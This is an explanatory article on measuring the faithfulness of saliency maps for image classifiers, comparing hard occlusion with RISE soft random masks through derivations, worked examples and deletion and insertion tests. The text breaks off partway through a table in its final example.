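# Soft random masks, hard occlusion and the measurement of faithfulness in saliency maps

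## What is a saliency map, and what does it mean to call one faithful?

A saliency map assigns each pixel of an input image a number for its importance to a model's output. Software usually displays it as a heat map over the original image, with red where the importance is high. People who build or audit image models use these maps to find out what a model relied on, for instance whether it called a scan cancerous because of the tumour or because of some text in the corner. The many methods for computing saliency maps often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Either some of those explanations described the model poorly or they measured different things, and a reader cannot tell which from the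 pictures alone.

One way to make a saliency map is to hide parts of the image and see how the model's output changes. This can be done crudely, by moving a grey square across the image, or with thousands of soft-edged random masks. The soft masks tend to give smoother maps. It is harder to establish whether those maps are also more accurate about the model, partly because people can easily mistake a plausible-looking map for one that shows what the model relies on.

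### Classifiers and class scores

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a number for each category it learned in training. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a typical one, trained on 1.2 million photos sorted into 1,000 classes. Given a photo of a car on a road, such a network produces 1,000 raw outputs. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities: P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), where S(c) is the raw output for class c and the sum runs over all classes k. The class score is the raw output or the probability for the class being explained, here "car".

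The choice between raw outputs and probabilities matters a little. Probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of "car" can rise merely because the raw output for "truck" fell. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used raw outputs when they searched for images that a network scores highly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used probabilities in *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which averages many random soft masks, each weighted by the class score the network gives the masked image.

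A saliency map is specific to one image and one class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photo of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used network, also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, while the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones.

### Two families of method

Some methods work from gradients or from the activity of units inside the network. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, which measures how much the score for "car", for example, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. In a colour image each pixel has three derivatives, and they kept the largest in magnitude. The computation is very fast because it takes a single backward pass through the network.

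Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, illustrate a problem with gradient maps using a linear classifier. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the derivative at each pixel is its weight, which is the same for every image. The map for a car on a road would therefore be identical to the map for an empty road. The problem is milder in deep networks because they are not linear, but Fong and Vedaldi suspect that it explains why gradient maps strongly highlight places where a person can find no relevant information.

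*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) moved the computation to the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. This gives a coarse map that can be enlarged to the size of the photo.

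Methods in the other family hide parts of the input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over a photo and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to test whether a classifier locates the object or just uses its surroundings. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photo of a car, the most active pattern detector in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activation in response to a feature doesn't necessarily mean that the class score depends on that feature, which is one reason to measure the output directly.

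Hard occlusion hides a region completely, with a sharp border, usually one patch at a time. A soft mask has values between 0 and 1, so the image fades out gradually at the border of a hidden region. In both cases, the fill is what replaces the hidden pixels. It can be black, a mean colour, a blur, noise or a second model's guess at the missing scenery (inpainting).

The two families also differ in the access they require. According to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), gradient methods use the model's internals, while methods that hide parts of the input need only the input and the output. An auditor can therefore apply plain occlusion or RISE to a model that a company serves online without revealing its internals. The drawback is computation, because every masked image requires another run of the model. Fong and Vedaldi's method is an exception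 to this division. It hides parts of the image with a soft mask, but it needs the model's internals because it uses gradients to search for the smallest mask that sharply lowers the class score.

### What "faithful" means

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on for a given input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define it in nearly the same way in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, and they give cases where it matters a lot. A clinician may use an explanation to decide whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence, and a US lender that refuses someone credit is legally required to give the reasons.

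An older and more demanding definition, from research on language models, requires an explanation to reflect the model's true reasoning process (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*). A saliency map can hardly do that, because it can show which pixels mattered but not what the network did with them. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation loses something and conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. The sensible question for saliency maps is therefore whether one map is more faithful than another.

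Even the modest definition leaves "depended" undefined. Suppose the score for "car" is 0.9, and it falls to 0.6 when black replaces the road but only to 0.8 when grass does. The output depended on the road in both cases, but by different amounts, and we can't tell from the photo alone which amount is right. Choosing one requires an assumption. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and that a map means little until its maker states them.

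The choice of reference can also decide a comparison in advance. To test whether Grad-CAM was faithful, Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well its maps agreed with those from hard occlusion. Over 2,510 photos, Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an earlier gradient method. Both correlations are weak, but the bigger problem for comparing soft masks with hard ones is that no method can score higher than hard occlusion when hard occlusion is the reference.

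Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people would point to or find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones. Its output may be very convincing, but nothing ensures that it reflects the model it is supposed to explain. They think this combination may be the worst case, and ask the reader to imagine a judge relying on such an explanation when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

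They therefore rule out human judgement of an explanation's quality in any test of faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This seems right for judgement by eye, but people can still check a map by experiment, for example by erasing the marked region and running the model again, because the model's response then determines the result.

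Recent experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared saliency methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. For malignant cases, most of the maps that target a particular class marked the lesion, so a radiologist might have found them about equally good. The researchers then suppressed parts of each scan in the order each map ranked them and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better. The best methods scored 0.336, the worst 0.447, and a random order 0.512. The classifier was only moderately accurate, but this is less of a problem than it might seem, because a faithful map should show what the model relies on even when the model is mediocre.

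*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies classifiers trained with guidance about which evidence to use. Some forms of guidance improved the plausibility of the saliency maps more consistently than their faithfulness. Another form could make the model more robust to misleading shortcuts and shift its preference towards the foreground, while the faithfulness score fell.

### The car and the road

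When Petsiuk and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers commonly graded saliency maps against boxes that people had drawn around objects. A map did well if the pixels it marked as important fell inside the box. They objected to this, using the photo of a car driving on a road as an example.

Suppose the classifier has learned that cars tend to appear on roads, so its score for "car" depends partly on the road. A faithful map will then mark some of the road, but grading against a human-drawn box that contains only the car counts this as an error. A map that marks only the car gets a better grade, even though it is wrong about the model. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that agreement with boxes measures how well a map imitates a human annotator. They propose two automatic tests instead, deletion and insertion, which remove or restore pixels in the map's order of importance and track the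 class score.

The argument depends on classifiers using an object's surroundings, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks on photos from which they had removed the object. The networks still classified around 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine classes. Networks with standard training lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own.

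*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) found the dependence between cars and roads, but in the opposite direction. A model that labels every pixel of a street scene scored 0.86 on roads in pictures with a car and 0.68 in pictures without one. The two sets of pictures could differ in other ways, but erasing cars from individual photos also made the road labels go wrong.

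In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed objects from photos and filled the gaps with an inpainting model. The missing object was still the top prediction, out of about a thousand classes, 13.3% of the time on average across six representative classifiers. When the researchers instead kept the object and replaced its surroundings with black, white or noise, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points.

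So classifiers rely mainly on the object, with some help from the context, and the objection is valid but limited. For an ordinary photo of a car, a faithful map should probably put most of its weight on the car, and a comparison with boxes will catch a map that is badly wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues still reported a test based on boxes, reasoning that a good map should do well on it if the model has learned to rely on objects. The comparison fails on photos where the model uses something other than the object, and those are often the ones an auditor most wants to find.

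Fong and Vedaldi found such a case. For a photo that a network labelled "chocolate sauce", their method marked the spoon, although one would expect the jar of sauce to matter more. When they hid each in turn, hiding the spoon lowered the score more, probably because the training photos of chocolate sauce contained more spoons than jars. A grader who compared the map with a box drawn around the jar would have marked it down, even though it had correctly shown what mattered more to the network's score.

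Marking the road does not by itself make a map faithful. A noisy map may mark the road by accident, and comparing the map with a bounding box cannot show whether that happened or the model used the road. The argument rules out the bounding box as a test of faithfulness but does not supply another test.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who calls a saliency map "good" may mean that it reflects how the model reached its answer, that it looks like an explanation a person would give, or that it helps somebody do a job. The third meaning is separate from the other two, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical system for text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights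 have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Smooth maps look better. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a study in which 58% of participants chose maps from a network with built-in smoothing as the easiest to understand. Another 15% chose maps from an ordinarily trained network, though participants often described those maps as too noisy. This result shows which maps people prefer, but leaves open whether the smoother maps were more accurate about their networks.

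Suppose the score for the car depends on the two visible wheels and a stretch of lane marking. A smooth map that covers the whole car will agree well with a human outline, but it will also give importance to the doors and roof, which didn't affect the score, and miss the lane marking. A speckled map that picks out the wheels and the marking would be more faithful but look worse. An engineer who wants to know whether the model will fail on unmarked roads needs the speckled map, while someone who only wants to check that the model responded to the car and not to the tree behind it may be better off with the smooth one. But speckle can also be error from averaging too few random masks, in which case smoothing it away could improve the map in every respect.

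## How do hard occlusion and soft random masks turn a model's answers into a map?

Both methods hide part of the photo, run the model again and record the class score. They differ in what they hide on each run and in how they convert the scores into a number for every pixel. Some features of the finished map come from these choices and would appear regardless of what the model relied on.

### Sliding a patch across the image

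Hard occlusion in its usual form has three settings: the size of the patch, the stride (how many pixels the patch moves between runs) and the fill. The software covers the top left corner of the image, runs the model, moves the patch one stride to the right, and continues row by row to the bottom right corner. At each position k it computes

drop(k) = f(I) − f(I with patch k hidden)

where I is the image and f is the class score. If the whole photo scores 0.9 for "car" and the photo with a patch over the front wheel scores 0.3, the drop at that position is 0.6. A negative drop means that hiding the region raised the score, which can happen when the patch covers an object of a rival class. The probability maps of Zeiler and Fergus hold the same information as a map of drops, except that low values mark the important regions.

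Patch size, stride and fill vary a lot between users. Fleuret's course notes, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, use a 32×32 patch with a stride of 2 and fill it with the mean pixel value. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64×64 patch with a stride of 8 for the occlusion method they compared with RISE. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills the patch with random pixel values.

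The size of the patch limits what the map can detect. A small patch may cover only half of a dog's face, and the visible half may be enough to keep the score high. A large patch covers the whole face, but it also covers the collar and some of the grass, so we can't tell from the drop in score which of these mattered.

When the stride is shorter than the patch, the patches overlap. The software can then assign each drop to the centre of its patch, or give each pixel the average drop of all the patches that covered it. With a 64×64 patch and a stride of 8, 64 different patches cover each pixel away from the image border, and each such pixel shares 56 of them with the pixel eight places to its right. The averaged map therefore changes little from one block of pixels to the next, even though every patch had a sharp border.

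### Averaging over random masks

RISE starts from a definition of importance. Let M be a random mask whose value M(x) is 1 if pixel x is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let I⊙M be the image after multiplying each pixel by its mask value. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of x as the expected class score given that x is visible:

R(x) = E[ f(I⊙M) | M(x) = 1 ]

If the masked photos that show the front wheel score 0.7 on average, and those that show a certain patch of sky score 0.5, the wheel is more important than that patch.

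Taken literally, this definition calls for a separate average for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image. A short derivation avoids that. The expectation is a sum over every possible mask m, in which each score f(I⊙m) counts in proportion to the probability of m given that x is visible. That conditional probability is P(M = m and M(x) = 1) divided by P(M(x) = 1). The joint probability in the numerator equals P(M = m) if m shows x, and zero if m hides x, so we can write it as m(x) · P(M = m). Substituting gives

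R(x) = (1 / P(M(x) = 1)) · Σ f(I⊙m) · m(x) · P(M = m)

with the sum running over all masks m. The score f(I⊙m) no longer depends on which pixel we are asking about. One set of model runs therefore serves every pixel, and the whole map is a weighted sum of the masks, in which each mask's weight is the class score it leaves.

There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws N of them at random and uses the estimate

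R(x) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ f(I⊙Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(x)

where E[M] is the expected mask value, 0.5 in the experiments. Since each run returns a score for every class, the same runs can also supply a map for every class.

This importance is an average score and not a drop, so an irrelevant pixel doesn't get zero. It gets the average score of all the masked images. If p is the probability that a pixel is visible, that overall average equals p times the average score with x visible plus (1 − p) times the average score with x hidden. Subtracting it from R(x) leaves

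R(x) − average = (1 − p) · (average with x visible − average with x hidden)

At p = 0.5, a pixel's excess over the average is half the drop caused by hiding it, averaged over everything else a random mask might hide. According to *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024), an older method that scores each region by the average fall in the output when the region is hidden would rank regions identically to RISE if both could use every possible mask. So it matters little whether a method uses scores with a region visible or drops with it hidden. RISE differs from ordinary occlusion in that it measures each region's effect while other regions are hidden too.

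### How RISE makes a mask

Petsiuk and colleagues worked with 224×224 images. Each mask begins as a 7×7 grid in which every cell is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to 256×256 pixels, making each cell about 37 pixels wide. The software cuts out a 224×224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction, so the grid's position on the photo varies between masks. The researchers settled by experiment on 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

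Bilinear interpolation gives a pixel at the centre of a cell that cell's value, and gives any other pixel an average of the four nearest cells, weighted towards the nearer ones. A visible cell next to a hidden one therefore fades out over about 37 pixels. The image fades to zero, and Pihlgren and Främling explain that the software first normalises the image so that zero stands for the mean colour of the training photos. Hidden regions therefore fade to that colour rather than to black.

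The RISE paper gives several reasons for this design. Hiding pixels independently could act like an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image cause large changes in the score. It would also allow 2^50,176 possible masks, and more possible masks require more samples for a good estimate. A 7×7 grid reduces the number of patterns to 2^49, or about 560 trillion. Bilinear enlargement also adds no sharp edges to the photo and produces a smooth map.

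Concerns about adversarial effects and the number of masks are reasons to hide large cells, but a hard-edged 7×7 grid would address them just as well. The only reason to prefer soft masks for probing the model is that they lack sharp edges. This is a reasonable argument, because a network might treat a sharp border as part of an object. Petsiuk and colleagues also list the smoothness of the map as a benefit, but give no argument that a smooth map is more faithful.

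Soft borders also don't stop a mask from adding evidence of its own. In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) built soft masks from the internal activity of vision transformers, networks that divide a photo into small patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. One mask hid a goldfish and left the background, yet the network still gave "goldfish" a score of 0.973, apparently because the blank area had the outline of a goldfish. When they added random noise to the hidden pixels, the score fell to 0.005. RISE should be less affected because a random 7×7 grid will seldom trace an object's outline, but this is due to the grid's randomness, not its soft edges.

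### A photo with four cells

An example shows what random combinations add. Suppose a photo is divided into four cells, A to D, and the model's score is 0.9 whenever A or B is visible and 0.1 otherwise. A and B might each contain one wheel of a car, and either wheel is enough for the high score.

When occlusion hides one cell at a time, the score stays at 0.9 if either A or B is hidden, because the other is still visible. Hiding C or D has no effect either, so all four drops are zero and the map is blank.

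If random masks show each cell with probability 0.5, every mask that shows A scores 0.9, so the RISE value of A is 0.90, and the same holds for B. Among the masks that show C, three quarters also show A or B and score 0.9, while one quarter show neither and score 0.1. The value of C is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and D has the same value. The two cells that matter, A and B, get higher values than the other two.

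Suppose instead that the model needs both wheels, so the score is 0.9 when A and B are both visible and 0.1 otherwise. Hiding either wheel lowers the score by 0.8, so ordinary occlusion correctly identifies both. Half of the random masks that show A also show B, so A's value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. A quarter of the masks that show C also show both A and B, so C's value is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

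| Model and method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough: drop from hiding one cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B is enough: random masks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both A and B needed: drop from hiding one cell | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Both A and B needed: random masks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The method worked for the redundant wheels because it hid cells in combination. Soft edges did not affect the result. The calculation used only whether each cell was visible, so random masks with sharp borders give the same numbers.

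Combinations also have a drawback. The random masks put A and B exactly 0.20 above C and D whether the model needs both wheels or only one. Software usually rescales a map to run from 0 to 1 before displaying it, which makes the two maps identical (1, 1, 0, 0), so a reader can't tell the two models apart. Hiding one cell at a time does distinguish them, but only because it misses the redundant wheels altogether. Showing one cell at a time, which Pihlgren and Främling test under the name "all but one" sampling, has the reverse weakness. It gives A and B 0.9 when either is enough, but 0.1 everywhere when the model needs both.

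Redundant evidence seems to be common, at least in transformers. Xie and colleagues masked ImageNet's validation photos and found that, for about 21% of them, the average score across the masked versions stayed above 0.9. This figure depends on their masks, which were similar to one another, and a 7×7 random grid could give a different one. Still, if a network stays confident under most masks, hiding a single patch will often reveal little.

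### Where the smoothness comes from

We can work out exactly what soft masks do to the map. Fix the shift for now, so that the grid always lands on the same part of the photo. Let Gⱼ be the random value, 0 or 1, of grid cell j. Bilinear interpolation makes the mask at pixel x a weighted sum of cell values,

M(x) = Σ wⱼ(x) · Gⱼ

where the weights wⱼ(x) depend only on where x lies relative to the cells. They are never negative, they add up to 1, and at most four of them are above zero at any pixel. Since each Gⱼ has expected value p, so does M(x).

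With unlimited samples, the RISE estimate at x equals E[ f(I⊙M) · M(x) ] / p. Substituting the weighted sum for M(x) and moving the weights outside the expectation gives

R(x) = Σ wⱼ(x) · E[ f(I⊙M) · Gⱼ ] / p = Σ wⱼ(x) · cⱼ

where cⱼ = E[ f(I⊙M) | Gⱼ = 1 ] is the average score when cell j is visible. So the map consists of one score per cell, 49 in all, with bilinear interpolation in between. If A and C are neighbours in the four-cell example, and A or B is enough, the pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.80. The model never responded to that pixel in particular. It gets 0.80 because it lies halfway between a cell with 0.90 and a cell with 0.70.

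The random shifts complicate this a little, because each of the roughly one thousand possible shifts has its own set of cell scores, and RISE averages the interpolated maps. The shifts add information, since a cell may cover the whole wheel in one position and half the wheel and half the door in another. But the average is smooth, because every map in it is smooth. For any classifier, the map can't change by more than about 0.027 from one pixel to the next, because cell scores lie between 0 and 1 and neighbouring cell centres are about 37 pixels apart. If a model responded only to a watermark five pixels wide, RISE would still draw a bump more than 70 pixels across, about a third of the width of the photo.

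The masks therefore make a RISE map smooth regardless of how the model behaves. A smooth bump may still describe the evidence quite well if, for example, that evidence is a dog's face 80 pixels wide. But an evenly shaded area in a RISE map doesn't show that the model uses the whole area evenly.

Soft masks affect the result at two separate points. They change the photos that the model receives, and so they can change the cell scores cⱼ. They also spread each cell's score over the surrounding pixels. The weight wⱼ(x) is exactly how strongly pixel x fades when cell j alone is hidden, so this spreading is per-pixel credit: pixels share a region's importance in proportion to how strongly the soft mask hid each one. Pihlgren and Främling separate the two steps and write per-pixel credit as a general formula,

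credit(x) = Σ hₛ(x) · aₛ / Σ hₛ(x)

where aₛ is the importance of region s and hₛ(x) is how strongly the mask for region s hides pixel x. Any method that gives each region a score can use it, including one that hides a single region at a time. They also replace bilinear enlargement with a Gaussian blur, so that soft masks can follow irregular regions that group similar neighbouring pixels.

RISE's software does not compute exactly what its definition describes. The derivation of the weighted sum assumes that every mask value is 0 or 1, so that multiplying by m(x) keeps the masks that show x and removes the ones that hide it. Petsiuk and colleagues then apply the formula to masks that also take values between 0 and 1. For a typical pixel, the soft mask equals exactly 1 only when all four surrounding cells are visible, which happens in one mask out of sixteen.

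With soft masks, the formula estimates an average score in which each mask counts in proportion to how visible it leaves the pixel. The original definition is the expected score given that the pixel is fully visible. If A or B is enough for the model, the formula gives 0.80 for the pixel halfway between A and C. The original definition gives 0.90, because the pixel is fully visible only when both A and C are, and any photo that shows A scores 0.9. The formula is arguably the better choice here, since the original definition would give the halfway pixel as much importance as A itself. But because the two quantities differ, the derivation can't show that the soft version is correct.

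### Several differences at once

Comparing RISE with sliding-window occlusion means varying at least five things at once. The table uses Petsiuk and colleagues' settings for both methods and assumes that occlusion averages the drops from overlapping patches.

| | Sliding-window occlusion | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in each run | One 64×64 square, about 8% of the photo | A random combination of cells, half of the photo on average |
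| Border | Sharp | Fades over about 37 pixels |
| Credit | Every pixel under the patch gets the same drop | Each pixel gets a share of the score in proportion to its visibility |
| Position | Regular steps of 8 pixels | A random shift for each mask |
| Runs of the model | 441, plus one for the whole photo | 4,000 or 8,000 |

If RISE does better on some test, any of these could be the reason. Pihlgren and Främling complain that papers usually present such methods as whole pipelines, so it is unclear which part is responsible for the performance. Their own experiments vary most of the parts separately but leave out the random shifts, which only work with a method that assigns importance directly to pixels, as RISE does.

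### Sampling noise and uneven coverage

RISE uses a few thousand random masks out of trillions, so two runs on the same photo give slightly different maps. Halving the typical error takes four times as many masks. In the four-cell example where A or B is enough, the true gap between A and C is 0.20. With 50 masks, the typical error in that gap is about 0.15, so RISE would rank C above A roughly one time in ten. With 4,000 masks, the error is about 0.017, so RISE would almost certainly rank A above C. However, a real photo has 49 cells, and many may differ by only about 0.02, which is close to the error with 4,000 masks.

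Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy, especially for photos with objects of different sizes, and they show failures in which RISE marks parts of the background as well as the important features. Their benchmark results barely changed over three independent runs, but those results are averages over many photos, so the errors of individual maps mostly cancel.

Sampling noise in a RISE map can be hard to see. Each mask is smooth, so a weighted sum of masks is smooth too, whether it contains 50 masks or 50,000. An error looks like a soft blob about the size of a cell, and so does a region that the model depends on. Running the method again with new random masks is a better check than looking at the map, because a blob that comes from sampling will probably move or disappear.

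Part of the noise comes from variation in how often each cell is visible. Over 4,000 masks, a cell is visible 2,000 times on average, but the count typically varies by about 32 in either direction. The RISE formula adds up the scores of the masks that show the cell and divides by the expected count of 2,000, so a cell that was visible 2,032 times gets a value 1.6% too high. In the example, A would get 0.914 instead of 0.90, even though every mask that showed A scored exactly 0.9.

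Xie and colleagues call this pixel coverage bias and explain when it does the most damage. Write each mask's score as the average score μ plus a deviation βᵢ. The uncorrected sum at pixel x is then

Σ f(I⊙Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(x) = μ · Σ Mᵢ(x) + Σ βᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

The first term on the right is the average score times the pixel's total coverage, and only the second contains information about which regions matter. If the model is confident under nearly every mask, μ is close to 1 and the deviations are small, so the coverage term dominates. After rescaling, the map mostly shows which pixels the masks revealed most often. For a photo of a dog sled, Xie and colleagues show a map that closely resembles the coverage pattern and highlights nothing sensible.

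Their correction is to divide by the coverage that each pixel actually received:

R(x) = Σ f(I⊙Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(x) / Σ Mᵢ(x)

The coverage term then becomes the constant μ, which disappears when the software rescales the map. In the four-cell example, A gets exactly 0.90 however many times it was visible. The correction doesn't remove all the noise, because C's value still depends on how often A or B happened to be visible alongside it. With 4,000 masks, the correction reduces the typical error for C from about 0.014 to 0.008.

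The published RISE formula doesn't include this correction, although Xie and colleagues write that it does. The formula divides by the expected value of the mask, and *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) likewise describes dividing by the fixed probability that a cell is visible. That number is the same for every pixel, so dividing by it can't even out differences in coverage. *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) treats the corrected version as a separate method, PCB-RISE, and runs it alongside the original.

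The correction should matter less for RISE than for the method of Xie and colleagues. Their masks follow the network's internal activity and overlap heavily, so they cover some pixels more than others by design. When they removed the correction, their method's deletion score worsened from 0.211 to 0.303 (lower is better). In RISE every pixel has the same expected coverage, and the unevenness shrinks as the number of masks grows. PCB-RISE should therefore help most when there is only enough compute for a few masks or when the model stays confident under almost every mask.

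Using a finer grid to sharpen a coarse map also makes it noisier, because each cell covers less of the photo and so tends to have a smaller effect on the score, while the sampling error per cell stays about the same. Small cells are also less likely to hide or show a whole feature at once. Sakowicz found that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side settle quickly but give blurry maps, and that grids with more than 12 give noisy maps unless there are more than 10,000 masks. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, saw the same effect when they adapted RISE to models that draw boxes around objects. They mostly used 16×16 grids with 5,000 masks, and reported that 30×30 grids left more "speckles" in the maps.

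*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested whether a coarse grid explained why RISE did badly on photos of manufactured parts. Refining the grid from 8×8 to 16×16 and then 32×32 gave no consistent improvement. For a small vision transformer, the deletion score got much worse, going from 0.656 to 0.989 and then 0.914. The experiment used only 50 photos for the finer grids, compared with 200 for the coarse one, and did not test the effect of using more masks. The result rules out a finer grid as an easy fix, but it doesn't separate the effect of resolution from that of noise.

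### The cost in model runs

Xie and colleagues took about 78 seconds per photo to run a vision transformer on 5,000 random masks, using a consumer graphics card from 2018. Their method needed about 70 masks and took just over a second, but it requires access to the network's internals. For object detectors, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues took 70 seconds per image to run 5,000 masks with one model and 170 seconds with another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) cites RISE's computational demands as a reason it remains a research tool for tissue images, where random masks may also fail to match real tissue regions.

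Hard occlusion doesn't necessarily take fewer runs of the model than soft random masks. It needs one run per patch position, and Fleuret notes that there would ideally be as many positions as pixels. His 32×32 patch with a stride of 2 has 9,409 positions on a 224×224 image, more than the 8,000 masks that RISE used for ResNet50. Hiding each cell of a 7×7 grid once takes only 50 runs, including one for the whole photo. If that version is compared with RISE at 8,000 masks, RISE gets 160 times as many runs, on top of every other difference between them.

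## How do the deletion and insertion tests work?

The deletion test removes pixels in the order of importance given by a saliency map, and the insertion test restores them in that order. Both tests track the class score as the pixels change, and each test's result is the area under the curve of that score.

### Flipping pixels and scrambling regions

The idea began with a test on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015). The paper presented layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a network's output among the input pixels by passing it back through the layers. To test the resulting relevance maps, Bach and colleagues used digits whose pixels ran from −1 (white) to 1 (black) and "flipped" pixels by multiplying them by −1. The average score for the true digit fell quickly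 when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, but slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero.

Bach and colleagues also tried flipping only pixels outside the digit. Flipping the most relevant of these turned a 3 into an 8, because the gap on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8. They therefore decided not to grade maps by the outline of the digit. Three years later, Petsiuk and colleagues objected to grading maps by boxes around cars.

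Photos have no obvious equivalent of flipping a pixel. Bach and colleagues warned that a grey box may hide a flower well but will hardly hide a grey road or the fur of a koala. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues instead replaced 9×9 regions with random pixel values. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowers the score, so the test shouldn't depend on one specialised way of removing information.

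Their procedure treats a map purely as an ordered list of regions. It scrambles the most relevant region, then the next, and so on for 100 regions, or 15.7% of the photo. The result is the area over the perturbation curve,

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ [ f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ], averaged over all photos,

where x₀ is the intact photo, xₖ is the photo after k regions, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. A larger value is better. It equals the starting score minus the average height of the curve, so it carries essentially the same information as the area under the curve over the same stretch.

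Samek and colleagues also ran the test with the regions in random order, which gives a score that any useful map should beat. On one of their three photo collections, gradient maps did not. LRP scored best on all three, though Bach and other developers of LRP helped design the test.

### The two algorithms

Petsiuk and colleagues extended the curve to the whole photo and added a second test that runs in the opposite direction. The deletion score comes from these steps:

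1. Run the model on the intact photo and record the class score.
2. Take the next N pixels in the map's order, most important first, and set them to zero.
3. Run the model on the altered photo and record the class score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve. Lower is better.

The insertion score comes from these:

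1. Make a heavily blurred copy of the photo, run the model on it and record the class score.
2. Take the next N pixels in the map's order, most important first, and copy their original values into the blurred photo.
3. Run the model on the altered copy and record the class score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copy matches the original.
5. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels restored and compute the area under the curve. Higher is better.

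(The published pseudocode for insertion records the score of the original photo in step 1. This looks like a slip, since the curve should start from the blurred copy.)

The two tests use different fills because a constant colour can create misleading shapes during insertion. If an oval region is restored on a plain grey canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. On a blurred canvas the restored region has no sharp outline, so Petsiuk and colleagues considered the problem less severe. They also chose the blur because it gave every method a higher insertion score. This is a weaker reason, since an increase shared by all methods doesn't help to tell them apart.

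The deletion test is designed so that the score drops sharply once the important pixels are removed. Blurring small regions doesn't achieve this, because a good classifier can usually recognize the object from the surrounding pixels and the coarse detail that survives the blur. The test therefore sets deleted pixels to a constant value. But an oval hole has as sharp an outline as an oval patch, so the classifier can still mistake it for a balloon.

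Other researchers have looked for a fill that avoids both problems. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, replaces the removed pixels using a simple inpainting algorithm so that the removal leaves no visible artefacts.

### An example with four patches

Suppose a photo of a car has four patches, which a map ranks from most to least important as wheel, door, road and sky. The tester hides them one at a time, once in that order and once in reverse.

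| Patches hidden | Visible, most important hidden first | Score | Visible, least important hidden first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four | 0.9 | all four | 0.9 |
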